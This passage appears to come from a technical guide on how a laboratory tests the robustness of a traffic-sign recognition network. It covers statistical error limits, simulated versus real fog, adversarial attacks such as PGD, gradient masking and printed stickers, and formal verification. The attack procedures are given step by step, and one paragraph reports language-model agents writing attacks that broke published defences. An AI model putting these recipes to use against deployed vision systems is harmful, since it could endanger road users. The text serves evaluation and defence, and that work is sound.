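A network may also fail on clear images because they differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. The draft standard gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany but used by Austrian speakers. Austria is outside its operational domain, so a poor result there does not contradict the developer's claim, but Austrian customers would want to know about it.

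Such a shift can reduce performance more than bad weather does. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained a network to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in 270,000 clear-weather images from one collection of driving data. On 1,140 photographs of real fog from another region, it scored 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained on roughly 800 of the foggy photographs scored 0.255 on other scenes from the same collection. The two test sets were not identical and fog explains part of the gap, but training on a few hundred local images evidently helped more than training on a very large number from elsewhere.

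The speed-limit plan already keeps roads from the training data out of the test. To measure robustness to distribution shift, the laboratory can also leave a whole country, camera model or season out of the training data and test the network on it.

### What 2,000 photographs can show

The 14 errors in fog give an observed error rate of 0.7%, but they don't establish that the true rate is below the company's limit of 1%, because the number of errors varies from one set of 2,000 photographs to another. A network with a true error rate of exactly 1% makes 20 errors on average, and about one time in ten it makes 14 or fewer.

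Statisticians allow for such luck with an upper confidence limit, which is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For a one-sided 95% limit, the tester finds the rate p at which 14 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

sum over k from 0 to 14 of C(2000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(2000 − k) = 0.05

Here C(2000, k) is the number of ways to pick k photographs out of 2,000. The limit is about 1.1%, so the test has not shown with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. The limit would be about 0.97% with 12 errors and 1.03% with 13, so the network can make at most 12 errors if the limit is to stay below 1%. Testing more photographs would lower the limit for the same observed error rate. With 28 errors on 4,000 photographs, which is also 0.7%, the limit would be about 0.96%. A later section discusses whether the camera should pass.

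The accuracy drop is also uncertain. If a network makes 4 errors on 2,000 test cases in clear weather and 14 on a separate 2,000 in fog, a rough 95% interval for the drop is 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

If the network makes no errors, the calculation is simpler. A network that is wrong 1% of the time gets n photographs in a row right with probability 0.99^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 photographs without an error support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The test needs few photographs, but it can reject networks that meet the requirement. For example, a network with a true error rate of 0.7% would make at least one error in 299 photographs about 88% of the time.

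The draft standard contains no formula for sample size, so the laboratory has to calculate the size itself before the test. Li and colleagues did something similar for their benchmark, using 273 images for each of 16 classes at every severity of every distortion so that a 3% difference between two networks would be statistically significant.

All these calculations assume that the photographs are independent of one another, which frames from the same video are not. Suppose the 2,000 images show only 200 signs, with ten frames of each, and the network misreads all ten frames of one sign and no others. Counting each image separately gives ten errors in 2,000 and an upper limit of 0.85%. But the laboratory has observed one failure in 200 signs, which gives an upper limit of about 2.35%.

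Driving datasets often have this structure. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 10,117 labelled frames, but they come from 151 clips of about 20 seconds each. It is safest to count signs or clips rather than frames.

These calculations are also valid only if the sample resembles the conditions of use. For example, a network might misread 0.4% of signs in thin fog and 3% in thick fog. If a tenth of the test photographs show thick fog and the rest show thin fog, the expected error rate is 0.66%. If thick fog makes up 40% of the fog on the roads where people drive the car, the real rate is 1.44%. Adding photographs with the same mix would make the 0.66% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

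Finally, the calculations assume that the laboratory reports every test it ran. Imagine a network with a true error rate of exactly 1% in each of 20 kinds of fog. It has about a 4% chance of making 12 or fewer errors in any one of them, but a better than even chance of doing so in at least one. If the developer reports only that result, it isn't good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. The speed-limit plan is safer because the network has to meet the limit in all four weather conditions, so a lucky result in one can't make up for a failure in another. The laboratory does need to calculate each upper limit at 98.75% confidence instead of 95% if it wants to be 95% confident that all four are correct.

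### Does simulated fog predict results in real fog?

The laboratory can photograph thousands of signs in natural fog only when the weather is foggy. It can instead make fog in a chamber or add it to existing images by computer, but then it has to show that the artificial fog leads to the same conclusions as natural fog.

A simulation can mislead testers in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. False confidence means the simulation misses failures that occur on the road, which can put an unsafe camera in a car. False alarms are failures that occur only in the simulation, and they waste engineers' time.

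The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloudy texture. More careful simulations, including the one by Mohamed and Huang, use a physical law in which distant objects fade more than near ones:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × t + colour of the fog × (1 − t), where t = e^(−β × distance)

The number β sets the density. At β = 0.03 per metre, a sign 10 metres away keeps 74% of its original light and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. The software therefore needs the distance to everything in the picture, and a wrong distance makes a sign too clear or too faint.

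#### Checking the weather itself

One way to check simulated fog is to compare it with real fog. For *SynFog* (2024), researchers filled an indoor chamber with mist, spread it evenly with two fans and measured its density with a laser. They photographed objects in the chamber every second as the mist cleared. They also built a copy of the chamber in software, with the same lights, objects and camera, and gave it the measured densities to compare its images with the photographs.

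Larger chambers can hold real road scenes. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes one at the French institute Cerema, with instruments that record visibility and droplet size. The chamber is 30 metres long, too short to test the speed-limit camera on signs 50 metres away.

A laboratory that reports only the setting on its rain machine could be testing much lighter rain than it claims. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements at a German facility where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. At Cerema, a setting of 175 produced about 139. In their own experiments, they measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found it uneven. They recommend choosing the sensor's viewing path, comparing the size and speed of the drops there with those in real rain, and then checking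 that the sensor responds the same way to both.

#### Checking the network's response

Simulated fog that looks more realistic to people does not necessarily make detectors trained on it perform better in real fog. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of images with fog simulated by a new method and an older one, and people found the new method more realistic in 93% of 440 judgements. But detectors trained with the two kinds of fog did not differ significantly when tested in real fog. People seem to notice colour and overall consistency, while a detector depends more on the details that help it recognise an object.

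The laboratory therefore has to compare the network's errors in real and simulated fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on artificially corrupted images with scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. The correlation was 0.759 when they averaged over all the artificial corruptions, 0.867 for snow alone, and only 0.349 for fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

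They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, so researchers do not need to collect real images of bad weather. That may be reasonable for comparing many networks on average, but it does not follow for a laboratory that must test one camera against a limit on errors in fog. Even a perfect correlation would show only that networks that do better in synthetic fog also do better in real fog. All of them could still make three times as many errors in real fog as in synthetic fog.

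Wang and colleagues compared detectors' scores in real and simulated weather. A camera-based detector trained on clear-weather images scored 7.9 out of 100 for finding cars in real fog, but 22.7 in the simulated fog that came closest. Simulation worked much better for light snow, where the detector scored 25.2 in real snow and 23.1 with the closest method. A detector based on lidar, a laser sensor, did better in real fog than in simulated fog, scoring 37.6 and 24.4. The real and simulated images showed different scenes, so part of each gap may come from the scenes rather than the fog. Still, the simulated fog clearly gave false confidence in the camera-based detector, so a laboratory can't assume that simulated tests are at least as hard as real conditions.

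Simulation can also favour the wrong network. When Mohamed and Huang tested detectors in synthetic fog, the one trained only on clear weather lost a noticeable amount of accuracy. In real fog it scored 0.065, slightly higher than the two detectors trained on synthetic fog, which scored 0.063 and 0.059. All three scores are very poor, probably because the place and the camera had also changed, so their order is weak evidence of which detector is better. Still, choosing a network by the synthetic test would have brought no benefit on those real roads.

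#### What a laboratory can do with simulation

Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough to test a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared matched driving tests in simulation and in the real world, and found that pure simulation understated how much real results vary. Mixing virtual objects into real sensor data gave the most realistic images. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with three calibrated fog densities, comes with a warning to confirm results on real measurements before applying them to real fog.

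For the speed-limit camera, the laboratory could photograph a few hundred signs in real fog, measure the visibility for each photograph, and simulate the same fog on clear photographs of the same signs. It would then compare the network's errors on the real and simulated images at each distance and fog density, and check whether the difference stays within a limit set beforehand. At an error rate near 0.7%, a few hundred signs would produce only two or three errors, too few to compare. The laboratory should therefore include fog thick enough to make the network fail often, and also compare the network's confidence in its readings.

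Such a check would cover only that camera, that network and that range of fog, and published studies give little basis for extending it to others. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as image quality together with the car's behaviour, and even combining measures does not show which differences would change a test's verdict. Until a laboratory has evidence for its own case, it can use simulated fog to find weaknesses, but it should measure the error rate in real fog.

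## How is resistance to deliberately altered inputs measured?

Random noise rarely contains the pattern of changes that would mislead a network, but an attacker can calculate that pattern. In an example from the German Federal Office for Information Security, an attacker alters the image of a stop sign so that an AI system recognises it as a 100 km/h speed limit. To measure resistance to such adversarial examples, a laboratory attacks the network and counts the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The result therefore depends on the quality of the attacks as well as on the network.

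### Searching for the most damaging change

During training, a program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ whose size is at most ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, δ is the list of changes to its colour values, L is the loss and ε (epsilon) is the limit on the size of the change. The altered image must also be valid, with every colour value between 0 and 255. Some attacks instead search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attacks.

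Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single colour value. The attacker in the speed-limit plan has an L-infinity limit of 8 steps. Researchers write this as 8/255 because they scale colour values to run from 0 to 1.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few large changes can cost as much as many small ones.
- L0 is the number of changed pixels, however large the changes are.

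A limit on the size of a change means little unless the report also names the measure used. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74. A common L2 limit in research is 0.5, which allows an attacker to change every value by about 2/255 or a single value by 127/255.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up over many values. Suppose that changing any one of the 3,072 values by 8 steps moves the network's score for "80" up or down by 0.002. With random noise, most of these effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who picks the right direction for every value can raise the score by about 6. Real networks don't add up their inputs this neatly, but the same effect helps explain why a network can cope with heavy noise and still fail under attack.

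To find the right directions, attackers usually use projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of it is:

next image = P(current image + α × sign(gradient of the loss))

The full procedure against an L-infinity limit is:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within the limit around it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Raise each value by a small step α if that raises the loss, and lower it by α if not.
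4. Apply the projection P, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit and keeps all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from point 2 for a set number of steps.

For example, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a colour value of 100 rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient stays positive. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. With an L2 limit, the attacker instead moves along the gradient itself and shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds the limit.

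The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs much less computation, takes a single large step. It often misses adversarial examples because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss further away. PGD can miss them too, and Pintor (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments*, lists the usual reasons. The attack stops early if it has too few steps and overshoots if the steps are too large. It can also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the loss worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Testers therefore restart the attack from several random points.

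### Attacks that see only the outputs

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient if the network returns a confidence with each reading. The attacker brightens one colour value slightly and sees whether the confidence in the correct answer drops, which gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient. Doing this for every value of a small image takes more than 3,000 queries per step, so practical attacks change many values at once. Square Attack, for example, recolours a randomly chosen square within the limit and keeps the change if the loss rises.

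If the network returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the network already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, as long as the answer stays wrong. Attacking a substitute network first, known as a transfer attack, avoids most of the queries this method needs.

A laboratory should run attacks that use only the network's outputs, even if it has the weights, because these attacks can succeed when something in the network makes the gradient useless.

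### Robust accuracy

The usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after every attack in the test. Suppose that the speed-limit company has retrained its network to resist attacks, and the laboratory tests the new version on 1,000 signs:

| Test | Signs read correctly out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 970 |
| PGD | 520 |
| PGD with a different loss | 560 |
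| Attack that sees only the outputs | 610 |
| All three attacks | 430 |

The network's robust accuracy is 43%, because it reads 430 of the 1,000 signs correctly under all three attacks. The 30 signs it misreads without any attack count as failures. Reporting only the result for the strongest attack, PGD, would give 52%. That is too high, because a real attacker can try all three attacks, and the other two cause the network to misread 90 signs that it reads correctly under PGD. The average of the three results, about 56%, would overstate robustness even more.

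With 1,000 signs, a rough 95% interval for the robust accuracy is 40% to 46%. This interval accounts only for chance in which signs were chosen. A better attack might fool many of the 430 signs that the network still classified correctly, so the true figure may be far below 40%. Attacks can give only an upper estimate of robustness, and ruling out further adversarial examples requires a mathematical proof.

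### Why a weak attack makes a network look strong

Some defences stop PGD without making the network more robust. For example, the camera's software might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the network. A small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. The laboratory would then measure a robust accuracy equal to the ordinary accuracy. But a change of 8 steps can push many values across a rounding boundary, and an attacker who knows which values to change can fool the network.

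Researchers call this gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common it was, using the term obfuscated gradients. They broke published defences by estimating a usable gradient. If a defence contained a step such as rounding, they ran it normally when calculating the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Later accounts disagree on how many defences they broke. Talluri (2026) reports seven in *AUTO-ART*, while Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report eight in *AutoAdvExBench*. *AutoAdvExBench* also counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

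Gradient masking can also happen by accident. Talluri describes 2025 research that found it in networks trained under certain settings with TRADES, a well-established method for making networks robust. Another group found that tests of "purification", which uses an image generator to clean the input, had relied on wrong gradients and too few random draws. When both were corrected, the apparent robustness fell sharply. A laboratory therefore can't rule out masking just because the developer is honest.

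### AutoAttack and RobustBench

At first, researchers mostly tested their own defences with attacks they had set up themselves. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a common test that combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the tester. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that moves an input into another class, and the fourth is Square Attack. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended networks and measured lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

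RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank networks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for one particular defence, and publishes the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. The leading results against L-infinity attacks are:

| Test images | Limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
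| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's own tables, and the ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). An ordinary network without a defence gets 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right and 0% under attack. The best-known early defence, from 2018, gets 44.04% right under attack. Defences have improved since then, but the leading one still fails on more than a quarter of the images, even though its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. It is unrealistic to expect a speed-limit network to get 99% of signs right under the same kind of attack, so it makes sense that the test plan sets no threshold there.

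The tables also show why AutoAttack alone is not enough. A defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would have put it first. An attack that approximated the gradient of its special component reduced the score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the same defence dropped from 44.78% to 42.25%. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, and its score of 62.12% may be too high as well, because Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack only. The gap is much larger for other defences, such as one that keeps only the strongest neuron outputs in each layer, which fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers used more restarts of Square Attack.

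Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best current defences. The main defence that has held up is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples. Bunzel also found that on ImageNet, the 30 robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. The retrained speed-limit network has the same problem. It misreads 3% of unaltered signs, so it would probably fail the company's 1% limit in ordinary weather. A laboratory should report ordinary and robust accuracy for the same version of the network, because a developer could otherwise quote the two figures from different versions.

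### Which attacks are strongest, and what do they cost?

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four robust ImageNet networks under both AutoAttack and 100-step PGD. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher under PGD. The difference is modest, but these networks were trained with a standard method and had no unusual components that would hide the gradient.

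Cinà and colleagues compared attacks more systematically. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest change with which any of the attacks succeeded. An attack scores 100 if it always matches that smallest change, and less if it needs larger ones. These are some of the results for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, where APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack:

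| Attack | Score | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD aimed at several wrong classes | 97.6 | 626 |
| APGD | 97.5 | 712 |
| PDPGD, another variant of PGD | 90.8 | 285 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 62.9 | 8 |

No attack scored 100, which supports using several. The comparison covers only gradient-based attacks, mostly with default settings, and the best change that the 102 implementations found may not be the best possible.

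For a laboratory, the most useful finding is that the same attack can score very differently in different software libraries. In one test with a different measure of perturbation size, APGD scored 90.9 in its original version and about 26 in a widely used library. The library restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, which used up the allowed passes before the attack had tried smaller changes. On ImageNet with an L-infinity limit, the original version did worse, scoring 39.1 against 97 for another library's version, apparently because the two used different losses. A report should therefore name the library, its version and all settings as well as the attack, since these details can matter more than the choice of attack.

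#### Automated tools

Adaptive attacks require an expert to study the defence, and researchers have tried to automate this work. Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the code of 51 real defences and asked them to write attacks. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. It ran 31 properly and obtained a usable gradient for 22, so most of its failures came before the attack itself. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. On 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises, a slightly older model succeeded 75% of the time.

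The cost was $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Coding agents have improved greatly since that test in early 2025, so 11 out of 51 probably understates what they can do now. A laboratory could cheaply use such an agent as an extra attacker against every defence. Anyone can check the altered images if the agent succeeds, but the laboratory learns very little if it fails.

Talluri's open-source tool, Auto-ART, includes more than 50 attacks and checks for signs of gradient masking before it runs the attacks that need the most computation. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masking, but it flagged only 12. The tool also uses a score that is about 30 times faster than PGD, although researchers have validated that score only on convolutional networks, an older design than many current ones. The tool can help a laboratory decide where to look first,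 but it is too early to treat a clean result from it as evidence that the gradients are sound.

### A protocol for the laboratory

A laboratory can combine these methods as follows:

1. **Check the attack software on known networks.** RobustBench offers more than 80 robust networks for download. If the laboratory's attacks leave an undefended network with 20% robust accuracy, or the CIFAR-10 leader with 80%, there is a fault in the software or the settings.
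2. **Run several kinds of attack.** AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum, because it combines different losses and includes an output-only attack.
3. **Use enough steps and restarts.** The tester can double the number of steps until robust accuracy falls by less than, say, half a percentage point, and then do the same with restarts.
4. **Adapt an attack to the defence.** The tester lists everything that happens to an image between the camera and the final reading, such as rounding, random cropping or a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, and makes sure that the attack takes all of it into account.
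5. **Look for signs that an attack is failing**, and repair it.
6. **Save the altered images as ordinary files and run them through the complete system.** Attack software often works with fractions of a colour step, and an image may stop fooling the network once its values are whole numbers.

The speed-limit plan fixes the amount of computing per attack, but it would be better to treat that amount as a minimum. Extra attacks on the same signs can only lower a network's robust accuracy, so they can't make a weak network look better, whereas extra photographs in fog could.

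For point 5, Pintor describes six ways in which an attack can fail, each with a warning sign and a remedy:

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the defence has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or missing | Replace that part with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| The defence uses random numbers | The same image gets different answers | Average the gradient over many random draws |
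| The attack software has a bug | The attack fools the network along the way but returns an image that does not | Keep the best image found, not the last |
| The attack has not finished | The loss is still rising at the last step | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The altered images fool the attacker's copy of the network but not the real system | Include the missing part in the loss |
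| The search is stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

The last warning sign is especially easy to check. With no limit on how much an image can be changed, an attacker can turn a 30 sign into an 80 sign, so any working attack should succeed on every image. One implementation that Cinà and colleagues tested this way succeeded on only about 43% of CIFAR-10 images.

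It also helps to compare the attacks. PGD should fool the network on at least as many signs as the fast gradient sign method, and an attack that uses the network's weights should usually succeed on more signs than one that doesn't. In the example above, the other two attacks succeeded on 90 signs where PGD failed. If the output-only attack accounts for nearly all of these, the tester should suspect gradient masking and return to point 4.

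Adapting the attack is the hardest part to turn into a procedure. RobustBench argues that adaptive tests take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardized. It accepts only kinds of network for which AutoAttack is mostly reliable. A commercial laboratory has to test whatever the customer submits, so it should report how it adapted the attack and how long it spent. Readers can then judge how hard the laboratory tried.

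### Tests with traffic signs

The German Federal Office for Information Security develops test criteria for AI systems and has worked with Germany's association of technical inspection agencies on requirements for AI in transport since 2019, according to its overview *Artificial Intelligence*. As part of the Office's research on traffic signs, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues tested two networks on photographs of German signs in 43 classes (*Robustness testing of AI systems*, 2021). The networks had accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%.

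Both networks scored at least 93.9% under random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. Under small L-infinity changes, the less accurate network stayed correct on about half the images and the more accurate one on almost none. A customer who chose by ordinary accuracy would have picked the network that was easier to attack. The more accurate network used images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the other used images of 32 by 32. Larger images give an attacker many more values to change, which may explain part of the difference in robustness.

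The researchers also inserted a single sticker into each image and varied its position, size and angle. Both networks did very badly. The stickers were digital, so the test did not show whether a printed sticker would work on a real street. The researchers expected specialised attacks to lower the scores further and carmakers' networks to do better, because carmakers have far more resources for training.

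Their score differs slightly from robust accuracy because it leaves out images that the network misreads even before they are altered. For the retrained speed-limit network, it would be 430 out of 970, or 44.3%, instead of 43%. The gap would be much larger for a less accurate network, so a report has to state which images the score includes.

#### Printed patches

An attacker in the street can put a sticker on the sign but can't adjust every pixel in the camera's image. The size limit then applies to the sticker's area, and its colours can be as strong as the attacker likes. The attacker designs the sticker with much the same method as PGD, but changes only the sticker's pixels and averages the loss over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Without this averaging, the sticker might work only from one spot.

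The RETIS laboratory at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa designs and tests such physical attacks, including billboards that make a network mislabel parts of a street scene. In *Research on Trustworthy and Secure AI at the RETIS Lab, SSSUP*, Rossolini, Abbasi and colleagues report that altered content can cause errors even when it is far from the object the network misreads, so covering or cleaning that object would not always help. The laboratory also built CARLA-GeAR, which places adversarial billboards in a driving simulator and supplies the correct answers for every scene. In tests with it, many defences against patches still had problems in complex driving scenes.

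For the speed-limit camera, a laboratory could design stickers that cover at most a tenth of the sign, print them, attach them to signs and photograph the signs from 10 to 50 metres away. It should repeat the photographs with plain stickers of the same size in the same places. If the network also misreads those signs, the stickers are hiding the number, and the company has an ordinary robustness problem that someone could trigger without intending an attack.

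### Do tiny changes matter if real attackers use stickers?

Many researchers doubt that tests with tiny pixel changes are a good measure of resistance to real attacks. Talluri criticises the reliance on a single measure of the size of a change when real attackers can combine several kinds of change, and Pintor calls for attacks that someone could carry out in practice. Even in the speed-limit example, an attacker who can alter images between the camera and the network would have little reason to stop at 8 steps, because they could replace the whole picture with a photograph of an 80 sign.

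An attacker may prefer a small change to replacing the sign, and one reason is to avoid detection. A person who checks the recorded images after an accident would notice a replaced sign but probably not a change of 8 steps. This reason depends on the threat model and doesn't apply to an attacker who needs to fool the car only once.

RobustBench gives a more general defence of testing with small changes, citing research in which robustness to them also helped with other things, including resistance to kinds of change that the developer had not trained for. Such tests are also practical, because two laboratories can apply exactly the same limit and nobody has to decide whether a slightly altered 30 sign still shows a 30. That is harder to decide when the alterations are large stickers.

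A network that resists one kind of change may not resist others. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks strongly disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the same images, 17 other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, a network can resist small changes to an image and classify images quite differently from people.

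The objection is therefore right that a good result on the pixel test does not show that the network can handle stickers. Little can be inferred about stickers from a robust accuracy of 43% at 8 steps, and a sticker test would still be needed even if the figure were 90%. A poor result is still useful because it shows that there are harmful changes a person would hardly see. For the speed-limit camera, the pixel test addresses the company's stated worry about images altered on their way to the network. If the company is also worried about vandals, it should add them to the threat model and pay for the printed stickers.

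## Can a laboratory prove that a network is robust?

A laboratory can sometimes prove that no change within a set limit will make a network misread a particular image. Failed attacks can't prove this. Nor can the laboratory try every altered image, because even the limit of 8 steps in the speed-limit plan allows far too many. Formal verification covers all of them at once by analysing the network's calculations.

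The standard for this work is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance, but proving it takes formal analysis. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a formula and runs a program called a verifier, which returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

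### The property to prove

For an image x and a limit ε, the usual requirement is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: class(x′) = class(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value, and ε is 8/255 in the speed-limit plan. A network chooses the class with the highest score, so the verifier searches for the smallest lead that the chosen class can have over any other class across all permitted x′. If that lead is above zero, the property holds.

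ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls this property stability. A network can be stable on an image and still misclassify it, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved stability.

### Calculating bounds by hand

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a single neuron calculates ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is smallest when x1 is 0.4 and x2 is 0.3, which gives 0.1. It is largest when x1 is 0.6 and x2 is 0.1, which gives 0.5. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output lies in [0.1, 0.5] for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

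A verifier can repeat this calculation for every neuron, layer by layer, to get bounds on the final scores. This is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, one of the methods in the standard. Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with a simpler description, here an interval, that is sure to contain them.

The bounds are often too wide to be useful. Suppose the network has two identical neurons, both calculating ReLU(x1 − x2), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if the verifier uses only the interval for each neuron, [0.1, 0.5], it can't account for the two values always being equal, so it calculates bounds of [−0.4, 0.4] for the result. In a deep network this excess width grows with each layer, and the verifier may fail to prove a property that is true.

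A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Interval bounds are sound but not complete.

### Tighter bounds

Linear relaxation keeps more information about how the neurons' outputs are related. For each neuron, the verifier stores two linear formulas in the inputs, one that never exceeds the neuron's output and one that never falls below it. In the example, x1 − x2 is never negative, so both neurons equal x1 − x2, and subtracting one neuron's formula from the other's gives 0.

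It gets harder when a neuron's sum can be either negative or positive, because ReLU then has a kink that no straight line can follow. Suppose the sum z lies between −1 and 1. The line 0.5z + 0.5 stays above ReLU and touches it at both ends. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below it. For two identical neurons, the difference is then at most:

(0.5z + 0.5) − αz

With a slope of 0 or 1, this can be as large as 1, which is no better than simple intervals. With a slope of 0.5, it is never more than 0.5, and the same reasoning gives a lower bound of −0.5, so choosing this slope halves the range.

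Branch and bound deals with the rest by splitting the problem into cases. If z is at least 0, both neurons equal z. If z is negative, both equal 0. The difference is 0 in both cases, so the verifier has proved that it is always 0.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques. The α part searches for good slopes, and the β part builds the condition of each case, such as "z is negative", into the bounds. Graphics processors calculate the bounds quickly. However, each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time.

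### Solvers and reachability analysis

A solver treats the question as a system of equations and inequalities. For each ReLU neuron, either the sum is at least 0 and the output equals the sum, or the sum is negative and the output is 0. The tester adds the limits on the input and the opposite of the desired property, for example that the score for 80 is at least as high as the score for 30. Any values that satisfy all of these conditions are a counterexample. If the solver can show that no such values exist, it has proved the property for those two classes.

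Solvers can in principle answer every such question for a ReLU network, but a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of choices, a number with 91 digits. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. According to ISO/IEC's draft specification 42119-3, solvers are generally more precise than abstract interpretation but scale less well to large networks.

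Reachability analysis calculates the set of all outputs that a network can produce from a set of inputs. Tools such as CORA and NNV represent this set by a geometric shape and carry it through the layers. The method is especially useful when a network controls a moving machine, such as a car. The controller changes the car's position, which changes the controller's next input, so the tool repeats the calculation for each time step and checks whether the car could come too close to the one in front. If the shape is larger than the true set, the excess carries over to the next step, which makes long journeys harder to verify. The standard treats environments with random elements, such as gusts of wind, separately.

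### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a different kind of guarantee that also works for large networks, because the tester only needs to run them. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This vote is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. A small change to the image hardly alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. The vote is safe against any change whose L2 size is below:

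radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

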